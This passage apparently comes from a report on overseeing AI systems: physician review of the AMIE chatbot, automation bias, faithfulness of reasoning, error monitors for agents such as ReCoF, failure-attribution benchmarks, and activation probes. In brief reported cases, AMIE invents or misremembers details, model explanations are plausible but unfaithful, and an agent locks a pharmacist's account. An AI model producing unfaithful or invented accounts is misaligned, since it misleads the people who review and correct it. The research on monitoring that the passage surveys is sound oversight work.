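Physicians took slightly longer to review an AMIE case than a clinician's case, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full written consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician with time for 10 consultations could instead review about 17 AMIE cases, not counting any follow-ups.

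### What the reviewers changed and what they could see

Across all three groups, reviewers reported a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. They edited plans most often, for example to add a test or send the patient for more urgent care. They also corrected details that the interviewer had invented or misremembered. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can find this kind of mistake by comparing the note with the transcript.

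However, the edits rarely improved AMIE's diagnoses. The independent physicians judged the diagnosis better after editing in about 7% of cases and worse in about 22%. When a human clinician had written the note, editing improved the diagnosis in 17–20% of cases. Some of this may reflect different ideas about what a good note contains. But if a system's diagnoses are usually right, review helps mainly by catching the occasional serious error, and 60 cases are too few to measure how often that happens.

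The reviewers could see every question AMIE asked and its justification for the diagnoses, but not why it asked a particular question. AMIE's running summary and changing list of possible diagnoses guided the interview, but Vedadi and colleagues do not list either as part of the cockpit. If AMIE asked about recent travel, the reviewer would have to guess which disease had prompted the question. Reviewers also often deleted the justification for the diagnoses to shorten the note, so a specialist reading the note later might not see it.

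By the time of the review, AMIE had also chosen which questions to ask the patient and when to stop. A reviewer could rewrite the conclusions but could not ask the patient anything without requesting a follow-up consultation, which happened in only 4 of the 60 cases. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they wanted more options, such as calling the patient, ordering a test or referring the patient to emergency care.

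### When the advice is wrong

Physician review depends on the physician noticing bad advice. Automation bias makes this less likely. It is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led one to reject it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

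Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physician's possible diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the partly wrong ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

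If the average covers all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Physicians given wrong advice also lacked the help that correct advice would have given them. Because the trial had no group without AI, it did not measure how much worse they did than they would have alone.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger drop. The 27 radiologists in the study first saw ten correct suggestions, which they believed came from a new AI product. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

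Physicians do not always defer to AI, though. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians written descriptions of difficult sepsis cases. Those who saw a single AI recommendation chose a treatment that experts considered optimal in 56% of decisions, compared with the 32% they would have reached by always following the recommendation. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment. Even so, both good and poor recommendations made them more likely to choose exactly the treatment named. They also did not do significantly better than physicians without AI, who chose an optimal treatment in 47% of decisions.

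The total harm also depends on how often the system is wrong. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), only 120 of the 5,264 predictions that pathologists saw were wrong. With the AI's help, pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses they had got wrong without it. They also got 32 wrong that they had got right without it, 12 of them by adopting a wrong prediction. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off, but the average benefit would not help a patient whose physician adopted a wrong diagnosis.

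*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real care. The researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied its assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish between notes from consultations with and without PreA, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether physicians would have caught a serious error.

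### Whether visible reasoning helps physicians reject wrong advice

Showing physicians an AI's reasoning might help them spot a mistake, or make the mistake more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer, presented as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

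Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7 points higher than the group that saw little or no explanation. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or the same one as the top entry in its list:

| What radiologists saw | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
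|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 88% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 94% | No such cases | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. That fits the comparison with the list of five, but not the comparison with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw wrong reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning. Radiologists also accepted nearly all the correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, which suggests that they weren't relying on the reasoning to decide.

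Some of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage of visible reasoning remained in an analysis that adjusted for such differences, but it was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. That smaller set excludes cases in which the reasoning might have mattered most, so it remains unclear whether seeing the reasoning itself helped.

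Other experiments also give little reason to expect explanations to protect people from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

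Citations may even make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer exam-style questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, and physicians who already found the system's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the same problem could also affect other systems that rely on links to the evidence, including those that American regulators exempt because a physician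 can review the basis of their recommendations.

Visible reasoning may also leave out what drove the model's answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested commercial models on medical questions and found that their explanations were often plausible but only weakly faithful. The same may be true of the reasoning that Spitzer and colleagues showed radiologists.

A direct warning about a particular answer may work better than more reasoning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six fictitious cases with recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. It scored 7.6 percentage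 points higher. But the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may detect those more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

### Questions nobody asked

All these experiments gave physicians a prepared case and tested how they handled the advice. In practice, an AI system may also leave something out, such as a question it should have asked or a test result it should have looked up. These omissions are hard to find in a final review because the reviewer has no record of the missing step to read.

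Suppose a 70-year-old woman tells a chatbot about a new headache. It asks about sleep, stress and painkillers, and suggests a tension headache. It does not ask about jaw pain when chewing or changes in vision, either of which could point to giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. A physician who compares the chatbot's note with the transcript will find every sentence accurate. The physician has to think of the disease unprompted to notice the missing questions, just after reading a plausible alternative. A line such as "no jaw pain reported" would make this even harder, because it is true whether or not the chatbot asked.

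A longer list of diagnoses might not help if the right one is missing. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that their list of five looked complete and made radiologists less likely to consider anything else.

AMIE left out about a third of the red flag items in its interviews. Vedadi and colleagues point out that good clinicians would not ask about all of them either, and the independent physicians thought AMIE had gathered too little information in only 7% of cases. Most of the omissions were therefore probably harmless, but a reviewer still has to work out which ones matter.

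Better records would make that easier. If the cockpit showed AMIE's changing list of diagnoses, the physician in the headache example could see whether arteritis was ever on the list and, if so, when AMIE removed it. The note could also list the standard questions that the chatbot had not asked about the patient's complaint. Ordinary software could produce that list from a checklist, but somebody would have to write one for each complaint and keep it short enough to be useful.

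The system can also prompt the physician during the consultation. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests questions, examinations and diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They listed the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, and consultations took about 11% longer with it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians put the same wrong diagnosis first in 56% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 39% if they could not. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was small. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

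### Where to place the review

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, propose letting agents search records and guidelines on their own but requiring a clinician's approval before any high-impact step. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent monitors the blood tests of a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and sends alerts, but a person must approve any change in dose. This directs the clinician's attention to the steps that could do the most harm or that nobody can undo.

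But if the warfarin agent misreads a dangerous trend and proposes nothing, nobody receives a request to approve, so somebody would also have to check the raw test results on a schedule, as with the surgical monitor.

A step that looks harmless, such as ending the interview, can also have serious consequences, because nobody can easily ask the patient another question afterwards. AMIE's physician reviews the message before the patient receives it, which is the obvious place for a check. A physician who looked at the case just before the interview ended could still have the chatbot ask about jaw pain.

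The main objection is the physicians' workload. The telehealth company Alan offers real patients a chatbot called Mo, and a general practitioner has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues argue that the number of available clinicians limits how many patients such a service can treat, so they moved the review to after the interview. Dinc and Ardic warn that an agent that sends too many alerts can tire clinicians, much as repeated approval prompts tire programmers.

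This objection is strong against checking every reply, but weaker against one extra check per patient. If checking the case before the interview ended took a tenth as long as a full consultation, the physician who could review 17 AMIE cases could still handle about 14. The harder problem is that a physician would have to be free at that moment. A clinic could avoid this by letting the reviewer send the patient a written question later and wait for the answer before approving the advice. That would work for a routine complaint, but not when a delay of a few hours could blind the patient.

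## Programs that flag a wrong step while the run is under way

A program can monitor a run and flag steps that seem wrong, so that people who can't read every step know which ones to check. Some of these programs read the trace as it grows, while others read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it acts. Even a correct flag can waste a person's time, because the agent may be about to fix the mistake without help.

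### How often agents correct their own errors

In October 2026, Duan and colleagues published ReInBench, a dataset of 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents operating desktop programs and websites. They found that the agents corrected 725 of the errors without help.

Two language models separately marked the errors in each trace. For every error, they recorded the step where it began, the step where the agent visibly noticed it (if there was one), and the step where the agent had corrected it. They also had to state what the screen or the tool's response would show once the error was gone, so an agent's claim to have fixed something was not enough for a "recovered" label. Three researchers then independently checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers went through the whole trace again and discussed it until they agreed. The researchers could see the models' labels,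 so they may have overlooked errors that both models had missed.

| Model | Tasks | Errors | Corrected without help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Websites only | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |

GPT-5's low figure doesn't show that it is worse at recovering from errors, because it worked on different tasks in a different harness. Its traces also lacked screenshots, which may have kept the annotators from confirming some corrections. The other three models worked on largely the same tasks. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8%. If newer models keep improving this way, more flags will concern errors that the agent would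 have corrected without help.

The median correction came two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on websites, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents usually noticed a mistake within about a step, but how long they then took to fix it was less predictable.

One run in ReInBench shows the usual pattern. An agent was searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it clicked the browser's address bar instead of the field for the departure airport, and at step 4 it typed "SEA", the code for Seattle, into the address bar. It noticed the mistake at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened Delta's site and resumed the search. A person who received an alert at step 3 could have saved the agent a few steps. But they would have had to stop other work, look at the screen and figure out which field the agent had meant to click, which would probably have taken more time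 than the detour did.

Relying on agents to correct all their own errors is risky, though. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected all their errors, 20.6% when they corrected none, and 18.0% when they corrected only some. A single uncorrected error may be enough to make a task fail. Task difficulty could also explain part of the difference, since agents would both correct more errors and finish more often on easier tasks.

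Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had corrected one error in a run, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that the agent reuses what it learned from the earlier correction. The figures would look similar if some types of error were easier to fix, because the error an agent had already corrected would more likely be one of the easier types.

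### Predicting which errors will last

ReCoF, a program by the same researchers, predicts at the moment of an error whether the agent will correct it. It receives the task and up to five recent steps, including the agent's reasoning and any screenshots. Several small classifiers, trained on earlier errors with known outcomes, each estimate the chance that the error will last. A language model processes the same steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A formula then combines the estimates with the verdict, and can weight each classifier differently depending on that verdict.

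The researchers tested ReCoF on 238 errors from desktop tasks that were not in its training data. They scored it by Macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for errors that persist and one for errors the agent corrects.

| Model that made the errors | Best alternative method | ReCoF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 74.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 73.0% |

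ReCoF's average relative gain is 9.02%, but most of it comes from Kimi K2.5, where the gain is 18%. The published accuracies imply that Kimi's part of the test had only 55 errors. In all three groups, no existing method did better than asking a language model whether the agent would recover.

The published rates also imply that the agents left 94 of the 238 errors uncorrected. ReCoF flagged about 65 of these, along with about 30 of the 144 errors that the agents later corrected.

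A live system would do worse than this, because the researchers told ReCoF which step contained the error. Another program would first have to find that step among many correct ones, and it would sometimes flag a correct step by mistake. The experiment also tested only prediction. Nobody stepped in at the flagged steps, so it doesn't show whether doing so would have kept the tasks from failing.

### Weighing an interruption against a lasting error

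The agents in ReInBench made 1,403 errors and corrected 725 of them themselves. A person who stepped in at every error would therefore interrupt the agents 725 times over errors they were going to correct, while a person who never stepped in would leave 678 errors uncorrected. The better policy depends on how much harm each interruption and each uncorrected error does.

Let p be the chance that an error will last, L the cost if it does, and c the cost of an interruption. If help always fixes the error, stepping in pays when

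p × L > c

The next table applies this to ReCoF's 238 test errors, using invented figures for lost time. An interruption takes two minutes of a person's time, and a lasting error takes either five minutes or an hour.

| Policy | Interruptions | Lasting errors left | Total cost at 5 minutes per lasting error | Total cost at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always step in | 238 | 0 | 476 minutes | 476 minutes |
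| Never step in | 0 | 94 | 470 minutes | 5,640 minutes |
| Follow ReCoF | about 95 | about 29 | about 335 minutes | about 1,930 minutes |
| Predict perfectly | 94 | 0 | 188 minutes | 188 minutes |

When lasting errors waste little time, using ReCoF loses almost a third less time than either simple policy. But if each one wastes a lot of time, the 29 errors ReCoF misses take far longer than the interruptions it avoids, and a person would do better to step in every time. If a lasting error wastes an hour and an interruption takes two minutes, a program should flag any error with more than about a 3% chance of lasting (2 ÷ 60). ReCoF could use a lower threshold, but Duan and colleagues chose its thresholds to maximise Macro-F1, which doesn't account for the time lost to errors and interruptions.

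A simpler rule would be to hold each flag for two steps and drop it if the agent has corrected the error by then. On desktop tasks, half of the corrections came within two steps, so this rule would avoid at least half of the unnecessary interruptions. It would also briefly delay the flag for every error that lasts. Duan and colleagues did not compare ReCoF with such a rule, so it is unclear how much the prediction adds.

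### Why waiting fails for irreversible actions

This calculation assumes that an error does no harm if the agent soon corrects it. That was true of the click on the address bar, but it is false for an email to the wrong patient or a drug that a nurse has already given. If the step does immediate harm D, stepping in beforehand pays when

D + p × L > c

A large D is enough reason to intervene even if p is zero, because the agent can't undo the harm by noticing its mistake one step later.

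ReCoF would also warn too late in such a case. Its input includes the screen or response that followed the mistaken action, so it can make its prediction only after the action has taken effect.

Agents in security and clinical work may also correct fewer of their errors. A desktop agent that types text into the wrong field can soon see the mistake on the screen. A security agent that wrongly closes an alert sees only that the alert is closed, and the next few steps give no sign that the attack was real. The agent that locked the pharmacist's account received the response "locked", which looked like success.

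A hospital could still use a predictor for steps that are easy to undo, such as searches and navigation, and keep approval prompts for the irreversible ones.

### Finding the faulty step after a failure

A program has to find an error before it can judge whether the error will last. Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether programs can find errors in finished runs, which is easier in one respect because the program can read the whole trace. A live monitor has to work from only the steps so far, before it is known whether the run will fail.

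*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. A program has to identify the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Human experts labelled these errors by judgement, without re-running the agents. In the original tests, the best method at finding the step identified it correctly in 14.2% of runs.

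Scores have risen since then. The benchmark has 126 runs by teams of agents that an algorithm had assembled, with an average of 8.7 steps, and 58 runs by a hand-built system, with an average of 51.6 steps:

| Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Always pick the longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Ask Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| Predictor without a language model | 36.5% | 24.1% |
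| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven methods, of which EMFA has the highest step accuracy. EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backward through the steps that supplied its information. Then it goes through those steps in order and marks where a mistake first appeared, where later steps passed it on, and where an agent corrected it. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges for each whether fixing it would have saved the run.

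On the longer runs, EMFA beat the previous best method by about two runs out of 58. It identified the responsible agent in 74.1% of those runs, so it often picked the right agent but the wrong step. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to know which agent needs new instructions, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to stop a run before a particular step.

The predictor in the fourth row, from *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026), uses simple clues such as a step's position, its length, and words that suggest an error or a disagreement. It had an advantage over Claude Sonnet 4 because Cha and colleagues trained it on other runs from the same benchmark. The result for the longest step is harder to discount. On the longer runs, choosing the longest step regardless of its content worked as well as using a capable language model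 that read the steps.

A flag that is off by a step or two would still help a person who reads the surrounding text, but the misses are often much larger. In tests with a small Qwen model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many guesses on the longer runs were more than 30 steps from the true error. Results on other data are no better. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents a method that averaged 34.1% accuracy across several kinds of task, compared with 25.7% for asking the same language model directly. On coding runs averaging about 120 steps, the method found the critical step 24.4% of the time.

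Some of these misses may come from errors in the answer key, since Shen and colleagues' restarts showed that human annotators can also pick the wrong step.

The other benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a program can find every error in a run, not just the decisive one. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The traces are in the OpenTelemetry format, so they resemble the logs an operator would have. A program must give both the place and the type of each error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines the strictest score, joint accuracy, as the share of reported errors that match a human annotation in both respects.

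Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the original test, with a joint accuracy of 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks, or 11% overall. It scored higher on location alone, at 55% and 24%. Length was part of the difficulty, as the coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process them.

Current models can probably do better, but a later result is a reason not to assume that they do. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces. The model never picked the exact faulty step, and it came within two steps of it in 18% of traces. Always guessing the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the coding traces. GPT-4o is an old model, so the test mainly shows why monitors should be compared with simple rules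 like this one, and is weaker evidence about the best current monitors.

Re-running the agent gives better evidence than reading its trace, but the number of runs grows quickly. Trying F different edits at each of T steps, with N repeats of each, takes T × F × N runs, which is 2,000 for 50 steps, two edits and 20 repeats. Cha and colleagues therefore built a program that predicts which steps would matter most, so that an investigator can re-run only those. On kinds of traces it had not seen in training, its top five steps included 93% of the ones that mattered most when the researchers re-ran everything, compared with 45% for random choice. Many of the traces were adapted from question-and-answer datasets, and repeating a re-run always gave the same result, which is rarely true of a working agent.

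### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A trace can show only what the agent wrote and did. The agent's activations may contain information that it never put into words, and a program can read them before the agent acts.

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list in one layer after another. A linear probe is a small formula that tries to read a single fact from the list, such as whether the next step requires a tool. It multiplies each number h by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

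p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the probe had the weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.9. The sum would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.6, which gives a probability of about 65%. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Researchers find the weights by adjusting them until the probe's predictions fit many examples with known answers, and they leave the language model unchanged.

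A probe can be accurate without being easy to interpret, because each number in an activation usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites the activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero at any given moment. An encoder computes the features z from the activation h, and a decoder uses them to rebuild an approximate copy ĥ:

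z = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and φ is a function that sets weak features to zero. Training rewards an accurate copy and discourages using many features at once. As a result, a single feature often responds to one recognisable theme, such as passwords. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, often with the help of another language model. The label is an informed guess about what those passages have in common.

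### What the Barclays probes can predict

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) combines these methods to monitor tool calls. Tatsat and Shater work at the bank Barclays, where an agent's mistaken call could place a trade or send an instruction to a client. In May 2026 they reported results for two downloadable models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

Tatsat and Shater used recorded conversations from Nvidia in which an assistant makes multi-step function calls. They cut each conversation off just before the assistant's next step and ran the text through the model. Then they averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, converted the averages into features with existing sparse autoencoders, and trained two probes. The tool-need probe predicts whether the next step requires a tool, with the recorded next step as the right answer. The tool-risk probe predicts whether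 the next call is low, medium or high risk, based on keyword lists that sort the tools. Reading data is low risk, creating a file is medium, and changing a password, sending a message or running a command is high.

| Prediction | Model | Always give the most common answer | Probe on features | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | GPT-OSS 20B | 51.5% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Tool needed | Gemma 3 27B | 50.9% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
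| Risk of the call | GPT-OSS 20B | 88.8% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Risk of the call | Gemma 3 27B | 86.7% | 88.5% | 96.3% |

The third column is calculated from the published counts for the probes on features. It shows that the tool-need probe had learned something substantial, but that the tool-risk probe's 90% is much less impressive, because nearly nine in ten calls were low-risk. For GPT-OSS, the tool-risk probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and classed 17 of the others as low-risk.

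The probes on raw activations were more accurate in every comparison, so a bank that only wanted the most reliable alarm would choose them. Tatsat and Shater still prefer probes on features because an auditor can look up which features contributed to a warning.

An agent's operator may not need the tool-risk probe, because once the model has written a call, the harness can check the tool's name against the same keyword lists before running anything. The tool-need probe could be more valuable, because a call that the agent fails to make leaves nothing for the harness to inspect. When Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 conversations, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those omissions. It also raised a false alarm in 225 of the 966 test steps that needed no tool. An operator could respond to each flag with an automatic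 reminder to the agent, so false alarms would do little harm.

Such a probe might detect that an agent is about to close a security alert without looking anything up. It would have been less useful before the pharmacist's lockout. At step 6 the agent needed to find out who ran the unfamiliar address, and it called the wrong tool rather than none.

Tatsat and Shater also tried the probes on a different benchmark without retraining them. The tool-need probe was right 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, which they take as evidence that the signal carries over. However, their published error rates for the two models imply that about 88% of the steps in that benchmark required a tool, so a program that always answered "yes" would have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma one. Tatsat and Shater say the warning thresholds need adjusting for new tools.

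Tatsat and Shater did not test a classifier that reads only the text of the conversation, so it is unclear how much the activations add to what a monitor could learn from the trace. For example, the probe gave a probability of 88% to a step that involved a request for Tesla's latest income statement, but the text of that request already makes it obvious that a lookup is needed.

### Predicting a call and explaining it

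Even a perfect prediction that the agent will call a tool would not explain why it does so. The labels of the strongest features behind the warnings describe the topic of the conversation. For GPT-OSS, the strongest features for tool need had labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language". For Gemma, the strongest ones for risk concerned passwords and logins. Before the lock at step 6, a similar probe might have reported a high-risk action and a feature for account security, but the hospital's analyst would have learned nothing about the sub-goal from step 2 or the evidence behind it.

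The features may also accompany a tool call without causing it. Conversations about finance contain many numbers and often require a lookup, so a feature for numbers would predict calls even if the model ignored it when choosing what to do. Tatsat and Shater tested the features' importance by setting some to zero and running the probe again. Removing the top ten changed the probe's answer in 4 of 10 cases for GPT-OSS, and removing 200 changed it in 1 of 10 for Gemma. But they changed only the probe's input, so the test shows which features the probe relies on. To find out what the language model relies on, they would have to change the features inside it while it is choosing its next step and see whether it makes a different call. They leave that experiment to future work.

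In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) did intervene in this way, though for a different purpose. They collected successful and failed attempts at the same tasks by GPT-5.6-sol, a closed OpenAI model, and ran the text of those attempts through three smaller open models. They used the differences in the open models' activations to calculate a direction that separates success from failure. They then added a small amount of that direction to the open model's activations before each of its responses. On 89 command-line tasks, the number completed rose from 30 to 35 for Qwen3.6-27B, from 18 to 23 for Gemma-4-31B, and from 3 to 9 for GPT-OSS-20B.

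This is better evidence of a cause than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers changed the activations and the agents' results changed too. The gains might be smaller on new kinds of tasks, since the direction came from attempts at the same benchmark. Because the direction relates to success in general, it doesn't reveal why an agent made a particular call, but researchers could use the same technique to test a specific explanation. For example, if a feature for "stolen password" caused the hospital agent's lock, suppressing that feature should make the lock less likely.

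### Who can read the activations

All these methods need access to the model's internal numbers, which a hospital can record if it runs a downloadable model on its own computers. If it uses GPT, Claude or Gemini through the provider's service, it receives text and can't run a probe. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index depend on those three families. Only the provider could run the probe, as Anthropic did when it examined its own models after the intrusions. A provider could send customers a warning score with each tool call, but they couldn't check how it produced the score.

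A customer can run the text of a closed model's trace through an open model and examine the open model's activations, as Du and colleagues did. *ReCast* (2026) similarly uses the internal states of a language model that processes the trace to locate the faulty step in a failed run. This may help find suspicious steps, but the activations belong to the model processing the trace, so they can't reveal a reason that the agent never wrote down.
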